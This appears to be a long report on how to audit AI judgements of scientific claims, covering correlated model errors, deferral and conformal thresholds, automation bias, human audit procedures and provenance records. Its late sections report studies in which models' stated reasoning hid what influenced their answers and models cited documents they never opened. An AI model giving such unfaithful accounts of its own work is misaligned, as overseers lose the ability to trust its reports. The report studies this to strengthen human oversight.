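The middle row uses the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured for written answers, across 15 open models and five sets of simple true-or-false claims. Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the answers from the models' internal activity, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activity another way, that share rose slightly.

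Adding more models helps less when they get the same items wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while unrelated mistakes would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more closely related.

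A model repeating the same answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Agreement between models is more useful for extracting simple facts from papers. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, had four models extract 22 details from each of 91 papers on AI for brain scans. All four agreed on 910 of 1,994 items. Of those answers, 129 did not match the experts' wording and 43 (4.7%) were wrong in meaning. Unanimous answers matched the experts' wording 97% of the time for the simplest details but only 38% of the time for the most complex, where there were just 21 unanimous answers.

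Whether a 4.7% error rate is acceptable depends on the stakes. If checking one detail costs $5 and catches 80% of mistakes, even a unanimous answer is worth checking when a mistake would cost more than about $130. Sanlier and colleagues estimate that human effort would fall by 59% if auditors accepted unanimous answers, quickly checked those where three models agree and fully reviewed the rest. That estimate assumes that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review, which they did not measure.

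Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, propose accepting a screening decision only when three models agree. The models agreed on between 57% and 85% of abstracts in six datasets. They report that full agreement was more accurate than a majority vote, but the comparison is uneven because they scored the majority vote on every abstract and full agreement only on those where the models agreed. Their figures do show that disagreement identifies hard cases. In one dataset, the majority vote was right on 95% of all 471 abstracts but on only about 70% (calculated from their figures) of the 69 where the models disagreed.

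Their workflow also has people screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts first, and the team abandons the automated method if the models do badly on that sample. Without such a safeguard, high agreement among models can mislead. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, found strong agreement among models but concluded that they were not ready to replace human screeners.

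A contradiction check catches some of the mistakes that models share. The system asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, both have made a mistake, and the system can detect this without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can't expose a mistake when the models consistently accept the false statement and reject its opposite.

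### Other reasons to send a judgement to a person

A system can also check a model's answer for hedging words such as "unclear" or "borderline". In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini reconsider its screening decision whenever it hedged or reported less than high confidence. This happened for 22% of records, and the model never changed its decision. They conclude that current models can't decide which of their own answers need a second look. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one small model in this way and never sent the hedged records to people, who might have found more mistakes among them. The study does show that asking the same model again can't replace an audit.

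A claim from outside the domain in which the system was tested should go to a person, because its score may be too high or too low without anyone knowing which. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) reports that language models were underconfident when extracting facts from drug labels and overconfident with radiology reports. It is hard to decide where a domain ends. A developer who tested a system on education trials might consider the text-message trial familiar, even if none of the test trials involved parents.

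A judgement can also go to a human auditor when it conflicts with other evidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection* (2026) describes software that compares each extracted value with values from similar papers and ranks the most surprising ones for a person to check. This would catch many misplaced decimal points. It would also flag real discoveries and miss errors that make a paper look more like the others, such as swapped columns that make a trial that found harm appear to agree with the other trials.

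An organisation can require an audit for whole categories of judgement, such as every outcome number in a medical guideline or every suggestion that a trial is fraudulent, instead of relying on warning signs. These judgements then reach an auditor even if their scores are overconfident. But mandatory review is expensive, staff may be tempted to label a judgement so that it falls outside the category, and auditors who find nothing wrong for weeks may stop looking closely.

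### Selective prediction, learning to defer and conformal methods

Researchers have developed three general methods for deciding when a machine should leave a decision to someone else.

| Method | What it sends to a person | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Judgements with confidence below a threshold | Nothing by itself, though a test can measure the error rate at each threshold | Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones |
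| Learning to defer | Judgements on which a person is likely to do better than the machine | Nothing about any single judgement | The people and conditions stay the same as in the training data |
| Conformal methods | Judgements on one side of a threshold that comes from human-labelled cases | A chosen error limit or catch rate, on average | New cases resemble the labelled ones |

Selective prediction trades coverage, the share of questions the machine answers, against the error rate among those answers. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested it with six models on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. They say that withholding answers often halved the error rate, but only when the system left out more than a fifth of the questions. When it withheld its least confident fifth, the error rate on SciFact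 fell from about 60% to 50%. On PubMedQA, the error rate rose slightly for all six models, so the confidence measure did not help there.

They also assign no penalty to a withheld answer. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, but an official who gets no answer has to pay an auditor or delay the scheme.

Learning to defer also takes the auditor's abilities into account. If neither the machine nor the auditor can judge a certain kind of claim, sending it to the auditor wastes money. To learn what the auditor can judge, the system needs past cases with a human answer and a known outcome, which are scarce for replication. When Mody and colleagues checked SCORE's human forecasts, they had outcomes for only 37 claims. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis doesn't cover experts who change or are unavailable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*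 (2026) studies systems that learn while in use, with a limited number of experts. These systems get human feedback only on the cases they defer, so they never learn directly about the mistakes they let through.

A conformal method uses labelled cases to set the threshold. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied one to AI-written answers about scientific papers. Suppose people have identified 99 citations that don't support the sentences citing them. Software scores how well each citation supports its sentence, and the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch 90% of unsupported citations, the developer uses the 90th score as the threshold and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation is like a random draw from the same pool, its score is equally likely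 to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 sorted scores, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%.

The method met its target on data similar to the labelled cases. Even with 25 labelled cases, it caught 92% of unsupported citations, while a simpler threshold caught 85%. However, the labelled cases were easy, because the unsupported citations pointed to unrelated passages in the same paper. When the passage was on the right topic but did not support the claim, the threshold meant to catch 90% caught only 37%. The developer can restore the target rate by resetting the threshold with harder cases, but people then have more flags to check.

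Even a valid guarantee holds only on average, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that this can hide poor protection for hard cases. If four in five unsupported citations are easy to detect and the system catches 99% of them, it can catch 90% overall while catching only 54% of the hard ones.

A buyer should also ask which error rate the guarantee limits. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system for screening eye images, distinguishes the error rate among automatically accepted cases from the rate of accepted errors among all cases. If software accepts 200 of 1,000 claims and 20 of those are wrong, the first rate is 10% and the second is 2%. A standard conformal method limits the second rate, but an official relying on the accepted claims needs to know the first. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) instead guarantees that a model's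 judgements agree with human ones at a chosen rate, so the model's judgements can still repeat people's mistakes.

### How PaperDoctor chooses its checks

In *PaperDoctor*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that sends each claim to the check that suits it and saves the most resource-intensive checks for the most important claims. It starts by checking every draft's writing, figures and references. A model also extracts the claims and labels the evidence each one needs. The label determines whether the claim goes to a check of the code, the theory, earlier research or the design of the experiments. Finally, the system plans which experiments to rerun.

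It ranks those experiments by importance to the paper's main contributions and by feasibility. When computing time is limited, high-priority experiments run first, tests of a finished model run before training a new one, and experiments that are ready run before those with something missing. The author sees the estimated cost and must approve the plan before anything runs.

In a test on 40 papers with code and data, the system found an average of about 44 experimental claims and made 14.5 plans to rerun experiments per paper. Of these plans, 7.7 ran and 5.1 matched the published result fully or partly. Plans that required training a model fully matched 11% of the time, compared with 49% for plans that reran a statistical analysis. Running the experiments that need the least compute first therefore postpones the ones most likely to fail, though many of those failures may come from difficulty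 rebuilding the original setup.

Lin and colleagues also asked 25 graduate students to judge 1,299 issues that PaperDoctor flagged in 30 of their own drafts. The students accepted 71% of the issues as real. They accepted 67% of those labelled "error", the label for high-confidence findings, and 71% of those labelled "warning", the label for low-confidence ones. An auditor who read only the "error" items would miss many real problems labelled "warning" and gain no accuracy.

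A ministry could use PaperDoctor's design but would need a different ranking, because PaperDoctor prioritises what matters most to the paper and the ministry may be relying on a minor result.

### Sharing out limited auditor time

When human auditors don't have time for every judgement that deserves an audit, the best order starts with those where an hour of auditing prevents the most expected loss. The figures below are invented.

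| Judgement | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Chance the auditor catches it | Hours | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack counts from one trial | 3% | $200,000 | 95% | 0.25 | $22,800 |
| Wording of the text-message claim | 15% | $10,000 | 90% | 0.5 | $2,700 |
| Replicability of the text-message claim | 40% | $10,000 | 30% | 3 | $400 |
| Replicability of a reading-list paper | 50% | $100 | 30% | 3 | $5 |

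Ranking by low confidence alone would exactly reverse this order.

The auditors' own corrections can improve the estimated chance of error. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested this on cancer patients' records, where a model had to decide whether each change of drugs began a new stage of treatment. Their method groups similar decisions and counts how often clinicians overturn the model's answer:

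chance of error = (answers overturned + 4 × starting estimate) / (answers reviewed + 4)

If the estimated error rate for a group of answers starts at 10% and clinicians overturn 5 of the first 12, the estimate rises to 34%, and patients with that kind of decision move up the queue. In simulations based on 136 patients, clinicians using this method had to review 45% of patients before the share with an undetected error fell to 5%, compared with 62% when the model's stated confidence set the order and 82% when the order was random. The reduction in reviewing may not be the same for scientific papers, but the method would suit extraction errors, which auditors can confirm quickly. The simulations treated every error as equally serious, so a claim auditor would also have to multiply the estimated chance of an error by the loss it would cause.

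Auditors who work through a queue ranked by risk never reach the judgements that look safe. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset built from papers on a metal-coating process, sends the riskiest extractions to human checkers and accepts those that are correctly formatted and numerically consistent, but a wrong number can meet both conditions. Auditors should therefore spend part of their time on randomly chosen judgements that were not flagged for review.

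Suppose a system makes 1,000 judgements, its triggers flag 150, and the auditors have time for 100. They could take 80 from the top of the queue and 20 at random from the other 850. If two of the 20 are wrong, about 85 of the 850 probably are too, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 25 to 250. Even from that rough estimate, the ministry would learn that its triggers are missing many errors. The random share should include claims that the system rejected, since the ministry would otherwise never learn how many good schemes it had turned down.

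## Carrying out the human audit

In a human audit, a qualified person reads the source, writes down a judgement, and only then sees the machine's. The order matters because people who see a machine's answer first sometimes accept its mistakes. In experiments, people with AI help have usually done better than people alone, but on average worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An organisation therefore has to test its auditors as well as its software.

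### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the software has copied the heart attack counts from the third trial of the heart pill, and the record is now in the audit queue.

1. The panel picks an auditor who can do this particular check and has no stake in the answer. Anyone used to trial tables can check heart attack counts, but judging whether the text-message trial used a fair maths test takes someone who knows school testing. The paper's authors, their close rivals, and employees of the pill's maker or the software vendor should not do the audit.
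2. The auditor opens the paper, copies out the two event counts and two group sizes, notes which table they came from, and saves the answer.
3. The system shows the machine's numbers, the passage they came from and the machine's reasons. The auditor may revise the answer, but the system keeps both versions.
4. If the auditor and the machine still differ, a second auditor settles the matter from the paper. This person sees both answers and the passages behind them, but not which answer is the machine's.
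5. The auditor records the outcome and the cause of any error.
6. Whoever runs the system uses these records to correct its error estimates and audit thresholds.

The software should hide the machine's answer until the auditor has saved their own, because instructions alone don't work well. At ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, the organisers banned some reviewers from using language models. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers afterwards, and 22.5% of the banned reviewers who answered said they had used one anyway (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

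The machine's judgement needs the same protection. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a version of GPT-4 was told to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. The answer was in the same message as the case, and the transcripts suggested that it influenced the model anyway. The system should therefore store the machine's judgement before the auditor starts.

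The cause of an error matters because different causes need different repairs.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread the page | Swapped columns | Change how it reads tables |
| The restatement changed the claim | "Was associated with" became "causes" | Change the claim template |
| The software didn't have the document | The number of dropouts was only in a supplement | Give it the supplements |
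| The auditor was wrong | The auditor copied the wrong row | Retrain the auditor, and don't count it against the software |
| Both answers are defensible | Two ratings of the same trial's risk of bias | Keep both answers and the reasons |

Auditors can easily overlook documents that the model was never given. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) warns that a model working from one PDF can give researchers the illusion that it has considered everything known about a study. A careful analyst would also look at the supplements, the preregistration and any earlier version of the paper.

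Audit results can reverse a decision about what to audit. Suppose the official decided not to audit every judgement that the software was 97% sure of, expecting 3% of them to be wrong. If random checks show that 12% are wrong, each audit prevents, on average, four times the loss that the official had assumed, which may justify auditing them all.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. An auditor who approves swapped columns makes the first kind of error, and one who reads only the flagged passages risks the second.

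In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report the experiment most like checking extracted data. They showed 2,784 people recruited online ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong.

| Error in the supposed AI answer | Share of the time people caught it |
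|---|---|
| Garbled number, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions people had been given | 31% |

Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, while a bonus for the top tenth made no clear difference. Participants rejected fewer wrong numbers when they had to supply the right ones. Everyone saw a supposed AI answer, so the study didn't measure how many errors they would have made without one. Still, an official who assumes that auditors catch 95% of swapped columns should test that assumption, because these participants missed nearly a quarter of similar errors even though finding them was their only task.

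Wrong AI suggestions can badly mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

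*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors were larger. Committing to an estimate first may have protected the experts, although the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

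The setting also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the other three studies that did so found only weak evidence of bias. Online workers like those in Beck and colleagues' experiment may therefore be worse auditors than people who need the answer to be right.

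Much less is known about automation bias in people who read scientific papers. Macnamara proposes randomly assigning researchers to extract data with an AI assistant, an AI second coder, an AI judge or no AI. The nearest existing trial used RobotReviewer, an older program that rates trials' risk of bias. *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) found that reviewers given a form the program had filled in were accurate 88.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for those given a blank form. The true effect of the program could be anything from a 9-point drop in accuracy to a 6.5-point gain. An average like this could also hide a larger effect on the trials that RobotReviewer got wrong.

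The evidence from peer review is mixed. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an observational study in which papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. But when Kim and colleagues randomly assigned papers to different policies, average scores were almost identical, at 3.32 where reviewers could use language models and 3.31 where they could not. The randomised result is stronger evidence about that policy, but the policy only let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their writing, so the experiment did not test how seeing a machine's verdict affects a reviewer.

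### When people and AI do worse than AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

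The same researchers had found this pattern in an earlier meta-analysis of mostly older AI systems, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), where the result depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone when the human was better, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An auditor who is better than the AI at the task can improve on its answers, but giving the final say to a weaker auditor can make them worse.

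*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports on a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with a language model had a median score of 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model gained very little of the improvement it could have given them.

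AI help has worked better in evidence reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of extracting data in six ongoing reviews, covering 9,341 items from 63 studies. In one, Claude extracted the data and a person checked it, and in the other people did all the work. The AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate, with major errors in 2.5% of items, and the human-only method was 89.0% accurate, with major errors in 2.7%. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The trial did not test Claude alone, and the versions it used are now old.

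AI assistance may work best when the AI finds the evidence and a person decides what it means. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested this with 66 law students who checked whether debt collection cases met legal requirements. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each requirement and highlighted the supporting text in the case file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, and they gained most on requirements that took a lot of searching. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they did not test whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

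### Judging independently or checking the machine's answer

The table compares people who saw the AI's answer from the start with people who did not. In the first row, the second group saw the AI's answer after giving their own. In the other rows, they had no AI help. The last row is from a pilot with only two researchers, described in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*.

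| Task | Saw the machine's answer from the start | Did not | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases (Everett and colleagues) | 85% | 82% | 631 against 688 seconds per case |
| Extracting data for reviews (Gartlehner and colleagues) | 91.0% | 89.0% | 41 minutes less per study with AI |
| Rating risk of bias (RobotReviewer trial) | 88.8% | 90.2% | 1.4 minutes less with the program, possibly by chance |
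| Extracting trial data (two-person pilot) | 85% | 80% | 83 against 114 seconds per item |

Only Everett and colleagues directly compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after. Their study of 70 doctors found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or time between the two orders. The doctors who judged first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), and neither order improved on that.

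*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter form of independence on ten existing datasets, including medical images, fake videos and online reviews. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

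Using an independent tie-breaker worked better than showing people the AI's advice, mainly because people often ignored good advice. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, the person switched only 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, the person kept that answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

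This is a serious drawback for an audit, which is meant to catch the AI's mistakes. The independent method was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the errors it let through when the AI was wrong were about three times as harmful as the errors it prevented when the AI was right, the advantage would disappear. Showing the second auditor both answers and their evidence might help, but Berger and colleagues did not test that.

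For low-stakes data extraction, checking the machine's answer against a highlighted passage is reasonable and saves time. For high-stakes judgements, the auditor should answer before seeing the machine's answer, even though there is little evidence that this improves accuracy. Answering first takes little extra work when the judgement is four numbers from a table. It also shows how often the machine and a person independently reach the same answer, which can't be known once the auditor has seen the machine's.

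AI can still help after reviewers have written their reviews. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2025. Of the reviewers who got AI feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

### Auditing judgements that nobody flagged

An organisation should mix its random sample of unflagged judgements into the ordinary queue, because auditors who can tell which judgements weren't flagged may check them less carefully.

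A sample with no errors does not prove that there are none, but it does put a limit on how common they are. If 1% of judgements were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. With a higher error rate, the chance would be even lower. An organisation that finds no errors in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size:

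upper limit = 3 / number of judgements checked

| Errors found in 300 | Rate in the sample | True rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The shortcut works only when the sample contains no errors. For samples with errors, the limits come from applying the same reasoning to the chance of finding that many errors or fewer.

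Small audits allow only weak conclusions. AI agents did most of the work for Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Even if they found no errors at one stage, the true error rate there could be as high as about 10%. They describe this as a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

The limit also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If auditors catch 80% of errors and find none in a sample of 300, the limit is about 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8). If they catch only 31%, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with conceptual errors, the limit is about 3.2%. The 300 judgements should come from many papers, because mistakes cluster in difficult ones. Auditors need to draw a new sample for each new version of the model.

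### Separate samples for high-stakes categories

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small but important category. Suppose a system makes 10,000 judgements for a guideline panel, and 200 of them are counts of heart attacks or deaths. If 40 of those 200 are wrong and everything else is right, the overall error rate is only 0.4%, but one in five of the numbers that determine the recommendation is wrong.

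A random sample of 300 would contain about six of the 200 counts. If 20% of the 200 were wrong, all six would still be right about a quarter of the time. Six correct counts can't rule out an error rate of 39% in that category.

The panel should therefore sample each high-stakes category separately. If all 60 sampled counts were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 5%. To show that fewer than 1% are wrong, the panel would have to check about 155 of the 200. It might as well check them all, since each takes a few minutes and the harm at stake, a heart attack, is irreversible.

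### Signs that an audit has become a formality

Auditors who almost never overrule the machine may not be checking its judgements carefully. Suppose separate checks show that 5% of the judgements are wrong, and auditors normally catch 80% of errors. An auditor who reviews 200 judgements should then overturn about eight, and the chance of overturning none would be less than one in 1,000. But an auditor might also overturn very few because the machine is nearly always right, so a low override rate should be investigated before anyone blames the auditor.

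Very short review times are another sign. Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend four minutes per debt case checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages. Trained law students took 14.1 minutes to apply the researchers' guidelines. Of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector, 4% had defects that should have prevented the ruling and 10% had defects that should have reduced the award. Longer reviews are not always better, though. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although slower participants were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

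The most direct way to test the auditors is to plant errors in their queue and count how many they catch. Two benchmarks for AI reviewers have useful designs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses subtle, clear and blatant errors, at most four per copy of a paper, and includes clean copies to measure false alarms. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created the seven that they all missed by deleting information from the paper.

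The planted errors in a test for human auditors should include omissions, such as a claim record that doesn't say a finding is limited to eleven-year-olds, as well as swapped columns and causal wording that the paper doesn't support. The test should also include plenty of correct records. Auditors should know that such tests happen, but not when. The organisation must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the records.

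Twenty planted errors are enough to show that an auditor has stopped looking, but too few to measure a catch rate precisely. An auditor who finds 16 of 20 could have a true rate from about 58% to 92%. Pooling results across auditors and months gives a better estimate, which the organisation can use to decide which audits are worth their cost.

### If the machine is faster and more accurate

Human audits may seem pointless, because there is good evidence that people can't keep up with the machine and that they make more mistakes than it does. Cao and colleagues found that software extracted trial data more accurately than people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about the AI reviews at AAAI-26, another AI conference, in which respondents preferred them to human reviews on technical accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews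 identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

An auditor who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the result, as long as the auditor's answer doesn't automatically replace the machine's. Suppose the machine copies 93% of numbers correctly, a person copies 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 24% of the numbers, and the machine will be right in roughly three-quarters of those cases. Always taking the person's answer would reduce accuracy to 80%. But if someone rechecks the paper and resolves nine in ten disagreements correctly, accuracy rises to about 96%.

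Human auditors can keep up with an AI system by checking a random sample of its judgements. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that the system's error rate is below 1%, whether it made 10,000 judgements or a million. They can spend the rest of their time on high-stakes categories and disagreements.

An audit also assigns responsibility to a person. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. ICML's rules made reviewers fully responsible for their reviews, whatever AI tools they had used. Patients harmed by a wrong recommendation need someone who can explain the decision, correct it and answer for it.

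Giving someone responsibility does not make them check more carefully. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions. An auditor who has four minutes per case and cannot stop a recommendation would mainly serve as someone to blame for errors.

The person who signs should therefore be responsible for what they can control, and have the authority to delay the decision. The chair of the heart pill panel can't personally check 10,000 judgements, but can decide how many the panel samples, find out how many planted errors its auditors missed, and refuse to issue the recommendation until somebody has checked every heart attack count.

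## Making each interpretation open to inspection

A reader who doubts a confidence score can use its provenance record to find the step that went wrong. The record doesn't explain why the model gave its answer, and experiments suggest that a model's own stated reasons are an unreliable explanation. No law requires most software that scores scientific papers to keep such a record, so a buyer usually has to ask for one.

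### What a provenance record contains

The official deciding about the text-message scheme has a score of 0.60. The record behind it could look like this, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text | Eleven-year-olds whose parents got weekly messages about maths homework did better in the end-of-year maths test (d = 0.20) | Compare it with the source passage |
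| Source passage | Second paragraph of the results, quoted in full. Trial 4417, 2,000 pupils | Find it in the paper |
| Evidence for | Conference paper: gain of 0.21, 2,000 pupils, trial 4417 | Open the study |
| Evidence against | Trial in another city: gain of 0.03, 600 pupils, trial 3902 | Open the study |
| Search | Databases, search terms and number of results | See where nobody looked |
| Model and version | Exact version, settings and all ten answers | Run it again |
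| Instructions | Everything the model received, word for word | Look for leading questions |
| Date | November 3, 2026 | Look for later studies and corrections |
| Score | 0.60 that a new, large study would find a significant gain in the same direction (0.68 before recalibration) | See which test it predicts |
| Calibration history | 30 of 50 earlier claims with similar scores passed | Judge how far to trust the number |
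| Checks run | Quotation matches the paper. Group sizes add up. No data available for a reanalysis | See what nobody has checked |
| Auditor's changes | November 5: replaced "children" with "eleven-year-olds", left the score alone | See who changed what |

The record should quote the source passage word for word, because authors revise their papers and a page number may later point to different text. Vendors retire old models, so the record should also include the model's full answers as well as its version number. Auditors should add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place, so that readers can see what the model originally produced.

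Software can fill in most of these fields as it works. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents spent twelve weeks writing research papers and kept a log that traced 1.92 million numbers in those papers to the files that produced them. Linking a claim to a passage is harder than linking a number to a file, because software can't guarantee that the claim and the passage mean the same thing.

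### Finding a mistake with the record

The official can't judge the model but can read the record, which shows that the original paper and the study listed as evidence for it have the same trial number and the same number of pupils. The listed study is a conference paper that reported the same trial early, so the software has counted one trial twice by treating the conference paper as independent support.

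The record also shows why the mistake was missed. The automatic checks and the auditor compared the claim with its own paper, and nobody opened the conference paper. Since the vendor has the model version, the instructions and the list of evidence, it can remove the duplicate and run everything else again. If the score falls to 0.52, the claim is about as likely to replicate as a typical one, since the base rate is 49%, and the official has even more reason to start with a pilot.

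A reader can find other mistakes in the same way. If the auditor had corrected the effect size on November 5, a score from November 3 would be out of date. If the model's instructions had included "explain why this finding is reliable", the score might be too high.

### Why a record is not an explanation

If the official asks the model why it gave the claim 0.60, its response might cite the trial's large size and point to the paragraph that gives the sample size. The record should store that response as text the model generated, not as a description of how the model arrived at the score.

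In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to questions and looked for cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%, though both models are now old.

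Citations can mislead in the same way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation correct if the source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model relied on the source. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach a source that happens to support it, which makes the citation correct but not faithful. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

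Newer systems show signs of the same problem. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 opened very few of the documents it cited, so it can't have relied on more than search extracts from the rest. Holtdirk and colleagues' agents did about as well without a paper's methods section as with it, so an agent's claim to have followed the paper's method would probably have been false.

Stated reasons are still useful as a list of things to check. The official can read the paper to see whether the trial had 2,000 pupils, without knowing anything about the model.

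### Testing what drove a score

The most direct test is to change the input and see whether the score changes. Suppose the model says that the large sample was its main reason for the 0.60. The developer runs several versions of the paper through it, ten times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the paper | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 |
| Without the cited paragraph | 0.59 |
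| Without an uncited paragraph of the same length | 0.60 |
| With 100 pupils instead of 2,000 throughout | 0.58 |
| With an unknown university instead of a famous one | 0.51 |

Removing the cited paragraph barely changed the score. That alone doesn't prove much, because the abstract may also give the sample size. But the score also barely changed when the developer altered the sample size everywhere it appeared, and it fell by 0.09 when the developer changed the university. The model was relying on the university's reputation, which was missing from its explanation.

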